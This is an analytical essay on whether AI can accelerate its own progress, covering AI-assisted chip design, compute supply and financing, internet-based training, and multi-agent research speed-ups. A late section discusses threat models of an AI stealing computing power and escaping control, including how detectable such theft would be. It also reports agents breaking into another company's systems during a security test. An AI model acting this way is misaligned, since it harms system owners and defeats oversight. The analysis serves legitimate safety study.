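AI does much more of the work at some steps of chip design than at others. It was first used for layout and similar optimisation problems, where software can try thousands of variants and score each one. Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of chip-design software, launched a reinforcement-learning tool for this in March 2020. Language models now write and modify RTL code, run the design tools, read the reports and fix errors. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that Nvidia trains models on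 its own circuit code and documentation, which no outside supplier has. Humans still do most of the architecture work, and OpenAI has not said that AI invented the architecture of its Jalapeño chip.

AI may be most useful in the last step, programming the new chip. Unusual hardware has often been of little use because so few people could write fast software for it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped the Jalapeño team get three models with freely downloadable weights running well within two months, although none of them had been in the original plan. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. Better coding agents therefore also help chips improve, because they make it worthwhile to build chips that would otherwise be too hard to program.

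### What the savings in Jalapeño and AMD's chips amount to

In early 2025, OpenAI began using its o3-mini model to help design the Jalapeño chip. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that this had reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the chip's vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers in parallel, and by about 10% in its matrix unit. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, that designers combine to build a block of the chip. One redesigned multiplier needed about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The changes worked in the finished chips.

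A percentage saving in one circuit block becomes smaller when measured against the unit that contains it, and smaller again against the whole chip. In August OpenAI had reported that AI beat the human baseline by 56% on a 16-bit multiplier, 21% on a 4-bit dot-product circuit and 10% on a 32-bit accumulator. Yet the whole matrix unit shrank by only 10%, and the vector unit by 8% on the figures of that time. If the matrix unit occupied 30% of a chip and the vector unit 10%, cutting them by 10% and 13% would free 4.3% of the chip. The true figure would be lower, because the percentages leave out the wiring and memory in each unit.

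Smaller arithmetic circuits don't necessarily make the chip faster either. Designers can fill the freed area with more arithmetic circuits, as OpenAI did, which speeds up the processing of long prompts. But this does little for token generation, where the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The chip's advantage in work per watt therefore comes much more from its architecture than from these savings.

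OpenAI's models also worked on circuits that AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, had already optimised heavily. They improved parts of AMD's next flagship GPU by up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA), the three quantities that chip designers trade off. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture. It also confirmed single-digit gains in key blocks of an upcoming processor. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* warns that 14% better PPA in a block does not mean a GPU with 14% more computing power.

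OpenAI calls this roughly a year of progress in less than five months, which would make design work on these circuits about 2.4 times as fast. This is the most interesting figure for the strong form of the claim because it concerns speed. But it covers only one five-month period, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether the next five months would yield as much. The models may have found savings that human engineers had missed for years, and the number of such savings is limited.

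Even on generous assumptions, the gain is modest. If AMD could repeat a 14% improvement every five months and it applied to the entire GPU, this would improve chips by about 37% a year, while algorithmic efficiency has been growing at least 2.5-fold a year.

### Can AI design a whole processor?

OpenAI tested this on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processor cores of the kind used in embedded devices. In one task, each model received the existing RTL code and had to make the core execute more instructions per second. In the other, it received written requirements and designed the core itself.

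A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check or used more than 16 times the area of the original. Otherwise, its score was the average number of instructions per clock cycle on programs the model had not seen, multiplied by the estimated maximum clock speed. The product matters because a designer can easily improve one factor at the expense of the other, for example by doing more in each cycle, which makes each cycle longer. OpenAI set the best result it observed for each core at 1.0.

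Across 9,881 runs, the newer models mostly did better, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores when each model had about 112,000 tokens. At that budget, all five models scored higher when they started from the written requirements than when they tried to improve the existing code. OpenAI's explanation is that starting afresh let the models omit features of the original cores, such as performance counters and some instructions, that don't help on the test programs. The higher scores therefore may not mean that AI is better at creating new designs than at improving existing ones.

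The area limit is also very loose, allowing models to use 16 times the area of PicoRV32. Because PicoRV32 is deliberately compact, models can easily make it faster by using more area. No AI chip manufacturer could accept that trade, since area is what OpenAI and AMD were trying to save. OpenAI concedes that a tighter limit and a timing check after physical synthesis would make the test more realistic. The test is good evidence that models are improving at chip design, but it only weakly indicates how they compare with professional engineers.

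Others have taken small processors further towards manufacture. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a processor in 12 hours, without human help. The processor scores about the same on a benchmark as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directing AI agents on evenings and weekends took a formally verified design to tape-out in five weeks, using a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many small designs share. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work, and the agents did the rest. Designing a small processor can now take only hours or weeks, but a leading AI chip is vastly larger, and its designers have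 far more to lose from a mistake.

The most ambitious example is Redwood, an AI chip from the startup Architect Labs (unrelated to Redwood Research). *Redwood* (2026) describes how two human architects wrote a specification and an AI system used it to produce the circuit code, tests, formal proofs and low-level software in under two weeks. When the architects changed the specification, a new version was running on test hardware within 48 hours.

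The test hardware is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. This makes it well suited to trying out designs, but it runs more slowly than a dedicated chip. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the speeds on a small language model with 0.6 billion weights.

| | Clock speed | Tokens per second | Power |
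|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood on an FPGA, measured | 250 MHz | 12.1 | none given |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, measured | 1,020 MHz | 28 | 2.59 W |
| Redwood as a finished chip, projected | none given | 49 | 1.335 W |

The projected chip would be 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's and would do 3.4 times as much per watt. The only Redwood that exists is less than half as fast as Nvidia's chip. The projected speed of 49 is almost exactly the measured 12.1 multiplied by the ratio of the clock speeds, 1,020 to 250. That is a reasonable first estimate, but it would be too high if the chip had to wait for memory, which does not speed up with the clock. The Nvidia chip in this comparison is also a small one for robots and drones, and Buntz (2026) notes in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* that Nvidia plans to release a much faster successor in the first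 half of 2027.

Architect Labs also used a Qwen model running on Redwood to help design the next version of the chip, and calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement. The loop is real but weak, because a model gives the same answers whichever chip it runs on. It would matter only if the next Redwood were so much faster or cheaper that Architect Labs could do far more design work. Redwood does show that a chip's design cycle can be very short. The company is still working on a tape-out, so it is unknown whether the result will hold once the chip is manufactured.

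### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip has been in use for longer than any of these systems, and researchers have fought over it for years. It does one step of the layout, the placement of macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays. The system divides the chip's surface into a grid and places the macros one after another. A conventional method then arranges the clusters of small cells around them. AlphaChip learns by reinforcement from a cost that the software can calculate quickly:

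cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that the method produced chip layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, replied that the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer of those that worsen the layout. He relied on two evaluations, one by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) and an internal Google one that he had co-written.

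In *That Chip Has Sailed*, AlphaChip's creators Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) object that Cheng's group skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips, and so removed its main advantage. They add that the group used one-twentieth as many machines to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested on outdated manufacturing processes. *Nature* investigated the AlphaChip paper and kept it, with an addendum. Google meanwhile used AlphaChip for 10 blocks of one TPU generation, 15 of the next and 25 of the one after.

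Cheng's group then revised its study to address most of these objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* uses Google's pre-trained model, about ten times as many collectors, longer training and modern processes. On a test block that Google had published, AlphaChip scored 0.761 after 55 hours on eight GPUs, while simulated annealing scored 0.750 in 11 hours without any GPU (lower is better).

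AlphaChip narrowly beat annealing on one of the largest blocks, with a quickly computed score of 0.943 against 0.956 (lower is better). But a commercial tool's layout of that block had 14% shorter wires and used 8% less power, even though its score was much worse, at 1.413. So the score is a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout. The same problem could arise wherever AI optimises a quickly computed stand-in for what engineers want.

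The dispute remains open partly because, as of November 2025, Google had not released all its data and code. Google's use of AlphaChip in real products is decent evidence that the layouts are good, since a worse TPU would hurt the company far more than an embarrassing paper would. Goldie and colleagues also report a blind internal comparison from 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. But outsiders can't check that comparison, and the public tests suggest the opposite. Neither side's evidence shows how much faster the TPUs became, which is what matters for self-improvement.

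Investors have nevertheless put a lot of money into the idea. Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). The company says it wants AI to improve the hardware it runs on, which would in turn improve the AI. Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company, imagines chip design taking days instead of two to three years in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. The company's plan depends on the strong form of the claim, and so far the evidence for that consists mostly of the founders' record.

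### Nine months, or more than three years

OpenAI (2026) announced that its Jalapeño chip went from design to production in nine months. The nine months run from the first RTL code to the tape-out, when manufacture begins. Peddie, in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, agrees with Shan and colleagues that work on the chip began in mid-2024, about 16 months before the tape-out.

| Date | Stage | Months since the start (approximate) |
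|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and early design begin | 0 |
| Early 2025 | First RTL code | 7 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 |
| May 2026 | First chips start running in the lab | 22 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes benchmark results | 25 |
| End of 2026 | Limited deployment planned | 29 |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned output | 40 |

Nine months is still very fast. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says the norm used to be 18 months to two years. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to AI, because OpenAI also spent a lot of money, hired very good engineers, had Broadcom's help and avoided risky new techniques such as stacking chips. Ho expects AI to speed up other projects too, but does not promise that they will take only nine months.

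If AI had eliminated those nine months and changed nothing else, the first deployment would have come after about 20 months rather than 29, making the whole process only about 1.5 times as fast. AI can also shorten some of the remaining steps, particularly the early design and the programming. The rest depends on the fab and on how long it takes to produce chips in large numbers.

The feedback loop also takes years. The first OpenAI model to work on Jalapeño was o3-mini, which will be almost three years old when most of the chips arrive in late 2027. OpenAI shortens the wait between chips by overlapping generations, with the second close to tape-out and the third already in development. But each chip still benefits only from AI that existed a year or more before it arrives.

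### What AI cannot hurry

Verification gets harder as AI produces more designs. When a model rewrites a working circuit, a tool can prove that the old and new versions behave identically, which is how OpenAI checked its changes to AMD's chips. A new design has no old version to compare it with, so engineers have to define correct behaviour and test for it, and they can miss cases. Redwood's blocks reached 95% coverage, a measure of how much of the design and its intended behaviour the tests exercised. A fault could still be in the untested part or in a situation that no one thought to specify.

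A software fault can be fixed with an update, but a fault in silicon can mean manufacturing the chip again. Companies are therefore reluctant to trust AI with the final checks. Ho says OpenAI used the standard tools for these because it had no real alternative. OpenAI and Synopsys are now training a model, GPT-Synopsys, to operate such tools. It may well save engineers a lot of time, but the design would still have to pass the tools' checks.

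Faster design hardly speeds up manufacturing. Ho says about half a year passed between Jalapeño's tape-out and the first working chips. OpenAI has since sent the fab a revised version that should do roughly 25% more work per watt. That gain is bigger than most of the circuit savings AI has found, and measurements on the first chips probably helped produce it. Faster design also doesn't help a company that can't get enough fab capacity, and new fabs take years to build.

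Some of the largest gains come from better manufacturing processes and memory. Jalapeño uses a 3-nanometre process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and a new generation of memory called HBM4, and OpenAI's models designed neither. To improve a process, engineers make wafers, measure them, adjust the machines and try again. AI could choose better experiments and replace some with simulations, but the remaining wafers still take weeks or months to make, which would hold back a million AI researchers even more than a shortage of GPUs.

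Companies may also choose not to build every improvement. Ho would not tape out a chip that was only 2% better than the last one, because so small a gain doesn't justify replacing a fleet of chips. AI may therefore find small savings continuously while the hardware improves in jumps, when enough savings have accumulated or a new manufacturing process is ready.

Finally, designers of a specialised chip have to guess which algorithms it will run. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, it would grow about 14-fold in the 29 months between the start of work on Jalapeño and its first deployment. The chip benefits from all of that growth if the new algorithms use the same operations, but if they rely on different ones, it could be a poor fit before it enters service. *Redwood* argues that this uncertainty does harm twice, first when designers add flexibility they may not need and again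 when new workloads still don't suit the chip.

OpenAI gave up some specialisation for flexibility by choosing one balanced chip over separate ones for reading prompts and generating text, because the mix of the two keeps changing, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The basic transformer design has also lasted since 2017, so specialising chips for it is less risky than the pace of AI progress suggests. But the risk would grow if AI took over algorithm research and began to find radically different designs. Faster progress in algorithms could then make specialised chips less valuable, unless the time from design to working silicon also fell.

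## Could AI get more computing power by buying it or by using networked computers?

A developer can get more computing power without waiting for better chips by buying or renting more existing ones, and the income from better AI helps pay for them. In principle, it could also combine thousands of ordinary computers over the internet. Purchases supply nearly all the computing power behind today's leading models. Training over the internet is still tiny by comparison, although growing quickly.

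### Revenue that buys chips

Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable AI raises output, the extra output pays for more computation, and the computation makes AI more capable. Output can mean either one company's revenue or a whole economy's GDP.

Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that the loop already operates within single companies. Whether it accelerates depends on how much extra revenue more chips bring in. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips, at constant prices. If 10% more chips bring in 10% more revenue, its stock of chips grows at a steady rate. Growth speeds up if they bring in 15% more revenue and slows down if they bring in only 5% more. The revenue gain depends on how much the extra chips improve the AI and how much more the better AI earns.

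The evidence is mixed on whether revenue keeps up with computing power. Revenue at AI companies has typically grown about threefold a year, while OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold. Anthropic is the main exception, with annualized revenue that rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). But algorithms also improved over these periods, so it is unclear how much of the revenue was due to the chips.

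Investors also pay for much of the hardware. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, though in February its revenue was running at a little over $25 billion a year. Anthropic was in a better position, with reported spending of about $6 billion in the second quarter against revenue of nearly $12 billion a quarter at the May rate. Where investors supply the money, a better model can attract funding for chips before it earns any revenue. But the loop from better AI to more chips can also break if investors lose confidence, even while the AI keeps improving.

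Some of the revenue goes to serving customers instead of research. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the more customers an AI company wins, the more it must spend on computing power. It often has to buy this capacity before it knows how much customers will want. If it buys too much, its profit margins shrink, and if it buys too little, customers run into usage limits and may leave. More efficient models may not free many chips either. Friar expects cheaper AI to make more uses worthwhile and so increase total consumption.

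### How fast the supply is growing

A company can get more computing power by renting it from another company, but this doesn't increase the world's supply. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that analysts use as a common unit.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the industry as a whole. The self-improvement loop can therefore look much stronger for a single company than for AI in general, because part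 of the company's growth comes from taking share from other users.

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has also grown quickly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The capacity that manufacturers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year as well, doubling every nine months.

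If the strong form of the claim is right, each doubling of computing power should arrive sooner than the last, but the doublings have been getting further apart. This trend should be read with caution because the figures did not yet include sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Raw computing power also understates what the chips can do for AI agents, which need fast memory and fast connections between chips as well. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure may matter more, since closing the software loop would depend on research agents.

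Most of the growth in AI computing power comes from higher spending, and a smaller part comes from better chip design, whether by humans or AI. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, while AI chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective a year.

### Memory, wafers and electricity

Spending more on AI chips doesn't immediately increase their supply. Each chip needs a logic die to do the arithmetic, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that production grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps. TSMC makes nearly all of the leading logic dies, three companies make most of the memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

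The main constraint on AI chip production has already changed once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest American designers of AI chips used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the constraint. In the second half of 2025, the four designers used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Their total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

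Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers, and even for its lithography machines. This is an example of the economic loop, since revenue from AI would pay for the factories whose output limits AI.

Advanced logic wafers have been less of a problem, because phones and personal computers use them too. Epoch AI calculates that the four designers took only about 12% of the supply by value in 2025. They could get more by outbidding other buyers, and AI chips' use of wafers could double three times before it took the entire supply. The shortage would then spread to every other industry that needs advanced chips, and only new factories could relieve it. Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

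The chips also need electricity. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. Chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, demand for electricity still rises about 1.8-fold.

Developers have so far found the electricity they need. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A company that can't get enough electricity in one place can link several of its own sites with dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an example of a 10-gigawatt training run shared by a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

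### Who pays for it?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. The publication considers capital, rather than chips, the main bottleneck. Epoch AI disagrees, citing Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed to lend nearly that much, with $34.5 billion for Google's TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for five data centres.

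The loan terms show how far the lenders trusted Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Those who lent the other $4.5 billion had no such promise and would be repaid last, but they get 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google gave similar support for the data centres. The case is good evidence that a fast-growing AI company can borrow against revenue it doesn't yet have. It is weaker evidence for the whole industry, because the arrangement needed richer companies that profit from the sales and were willing to take on the risk. Such companies are also stretching their own finances. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

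AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading AI companies use most of the world's AI chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if this spending more than doubled every year. Three doublings would bring it to about 8% of world output and a fourth to about 16%, unless output grew much faster.

In the GDP version of the loop, AI makes output grow faster, and the larger economy buys more chips. There is little sign of this yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Gains of that size would not pay for annual doublings. The economic loop is strong for a few companies but so far weak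 in the wider economy, which would eventually have to pay for the chips.

### Running a model on scattered computers

A huge number of computers also sit idle for much of the day. How useful they could be depends on whether they would run a finished model or train a new one.

A model small enough to run on one machine hardly needs a network, because the machine only receives a task and sends back an answer. A larger model can be split across machines, each holding some of its layers and passing an intermediate result to the next. These results are small. In a typical model with about 70 billion parameters (also called weights), each result is 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A 100-megabit line can send that in 1.3 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from the distance between the machines, which the data must cross again for every token.

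BigScience's *Petals* runs models on a network of volunteers' computers. It produces up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model and up to four with a 180-billion-parameter model. That is fast enough for a chatbot but very slow for a research agent, which may generate many thousands of tokens per task.

Even phones can contribute computing power. Comben reports in *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* that the company Acurast claims its roughly 40,000 active phones match about 2,340 high-end servers, or about 17 phones per server. But a phone has too little memory to run a leading model, and Acurast recommends its network mainly for jobs that suit ordinary processors.

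### Training over the internet

Training requires much more communication. In the usual method, many copies of the model each process a different part of the data, and after every step they average their updates so that all copies stay the same. An update contains one number for every parameter, so for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, it takes up two terabytes. Sending it once over a line that carries 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours, while a whole training step in a data centre can take less than a second.

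Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in the usual way would take about 5,000 years over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second.

The main remedy is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each machine takes many steps on its own and then shares only the total change. The method works with up to 500 steps between exchanges, though the results are slightly worse. In the trillion-parameter example, 44 hours of sending would then cover 500 steps, or about five minutes per step.

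Developers can also shrink each update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections. After every 30 steps, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and kept the remainder to add to later updates. Including the bits that record each number's position, this takes about 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 16. At that size, our 100-megabit line could send the trillion-parameter update in about 36 minutes. In the Covenant run, participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so their chips were busy almost 95% of the time.

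Even with compression, every participant in this method needs enough memory to hold the entire model. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data centre chips that few people have at home.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on mostly consumer graphics cards. They divided the model into seven stages so that each machine held only one, and compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Contributors ran 330 machines over 40 days, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When a machine disappeared, the software sent its work to another one holding the same stage. The network got 63% as much training out of its computing power as a data centre with H100s would have.

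Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because scattered machines can generate attempts at a problem and send back the text while a central group of chips updates the model. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the model. Each machine still has to download new versions of the model, which takes about 85 minutes on a 100-megabit line at two bytes per parameter. However, the method still works when attempts come from a version a few steps old.

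### How far internet training could go

The table lists the largest runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet. The computation figures are estimates based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for every token of training data.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
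| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | None given | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 participants at a time, with at least eight B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (the *Agora* run) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | None given | 48 A100s | None given |

Orion-100B has the most parameters. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that it trained at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. Cruz describes this as an early training run, so it shows that the method works at this size, but not what a finished model could do. Its chips were also in five American data centres, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*.

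Covenant-72B is the largest by known computation, and it performs respectably. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data. But LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and the leading models have improved greatly since then.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much as Consilience, so it hardly changes that comparison. But computation in internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

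Epoch AI doubts that they will continue. It considers much larger runs technically feasible, but doesn't expect the networks to attract enough hardware this decade. Its low comparison is Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it did 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Its high comparison is the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train AI, so the comparison only shows how much money a scattered network can attract when it pays its members. The two cases suggest that today's largest training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

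More participants also make training less efficient. With DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result. A company that can afford the best chips therefore has good reason to put them in one place.

Home computers look even weaker next to the largest data centres. The *Agora* network processed 170,000 tokens a second, at 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of pooled capacity. Its total capacity was therefore about 40,000 trillion operations a second, roughly that of 40 H100s. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, was due to reach the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s in 2026. Matching that would take about 11 million machines like those of *Agora*'s 330 contributors, or several million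 if many of the 330 were offline at any given time. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity at a single site has been doubling every seven months.

Much of the useful idle computing power is probably in other data centres. In late 2025 the largest site had less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. But owners of spare AI chips can rent them out, so a developer will have to pay to use them. The hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026.

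### Taking computing power without permission

In the older accounts by Yudkowsky and MIRI, an AI might steal its computing power. This was a more plausible way to get vast computing power when most of it was in ordinary machines. At its peak, Folding@home, a network of volunteers' computers, had more computing power than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A single leading AI data centre in late 2025 could do more than 120 times as many operations a second as Folding@home did, although the data centre's figure counts less precise arithmetic. An AI that took over millions of home computers would still have less computing power than its developer can get by contract.

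Slow connections would limit what an AI could do with stolen computers. They could run separate copies of a small enough model, but training a leading model would require steady communication among machines whose owners might switch them off at any moment. Even legitimate networks with willing participants face this difficulty.

A large theft would also be hard to hide. A graphics card at full load uses a lot of electricity and slows down its owner's other work, and cloud companies meter every hour because they charge for it. If the owners of 1,000 machines each had only a 1% chance of noticing in a given month, the chance that none of them would notice that month would be below one in 20,000. One discovery need not expose the whole network, but investigators would then know what to look for elsewhere. Governments would find thousands of scattered machines harder to track than a few enormous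 data centres, which makes a small network more plausible than a large one.

Unauthorised access has already happened. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security test, broke into another company's systems to get private information. They worry that more capable systems might keep running outside their developers' control and form networks that are difficult to shut down. A few hundred machines might be enough for that, though they would barely speed up AI research.

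## How much faster does research go when it is divided among many AI agents?

Extra computing power speeds up research only if there is useful work for it to do. One use is to run more AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's AI. But 20 million researchers would not be 10,000 times as fast as 2,000, because they could not all do useful work at the same time.

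### How a thousand agents divided one proof

In November 2026 Anthropic assigned 1,000 agents to formalise Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by rewriting it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that the agents took 28.7 hours.

The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. Anthropic made one agent the lead, with the other 999 as helpers, and told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts. The agents also received a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, but they had to work out its details and how to organise themselves. Each agent had its own virtual machine and branch of the project. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They submitted finished proofs to a shared version of the project,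 where a grader checked them.

The lead began by assigning 16 or 17 helpers to each statement, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. After 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements, and the helpers judged 47 others too hard for the time available. The lead set those aside and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. When the team returned to the harder statements, the helpers increasingly created subtasks and picked them up without waiting for the lead.

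The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. When almost everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole assembled proof 18 minutes later.

Anthropic had already formalised the theorem in September, when dozens of agents took 11 days. The larger team was about nine times as fast and used a third as many tokens. If "dozens" means 50, it had 20 times as many agents. It also had a newer model and 47 lemmas, or auxiliary results, that the September team had proved, but it lacked that team's specialised platform and human direction. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the speed-up came from the number of agents.

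### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use a simple formula, Amdahl's law, for the most that a team can gain by dividing a job. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, and N agents split the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose 5% of a project has to happen in sequence. With 1,000 agents, the project takes 0.05 + 0.95/1,000 = 0.05095 of the original time, so it goes about 19.6 times as fast. Adding agents doesn't shorten the sequential 5%, so the project can never go more than 20 times as fast.

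| Agents | Speed-up if 5% is sequential | Speed-up if 1% is sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100 |

If 5% of a project's work must be done in sequence, going from 100 agents to 1,000 makes the project only 17% faster. Cutting the sequential share to 1% makes the project more than four times as fast with the same 1,000 agents.

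When training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct its own sub-agents, its developers counted the lead agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group (gu-log, 2026). If the lead takes 10 steps and three parallel sub-agents take 20, 20 and 50, the total is 60 rather than 100. Splitting up the 20-step jobs would not reduce that total, so the model gains nothing from dividing work in ways that save no time.

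People still do much of the sequential work in AI research. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. It now also has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. That is useful, but far from enough to replace human review.

Amdahl's law also overestimates the speedup, because it treats the other 95% of the work as perfectly divisible. In practice, agents duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

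### The parallelisation penalty

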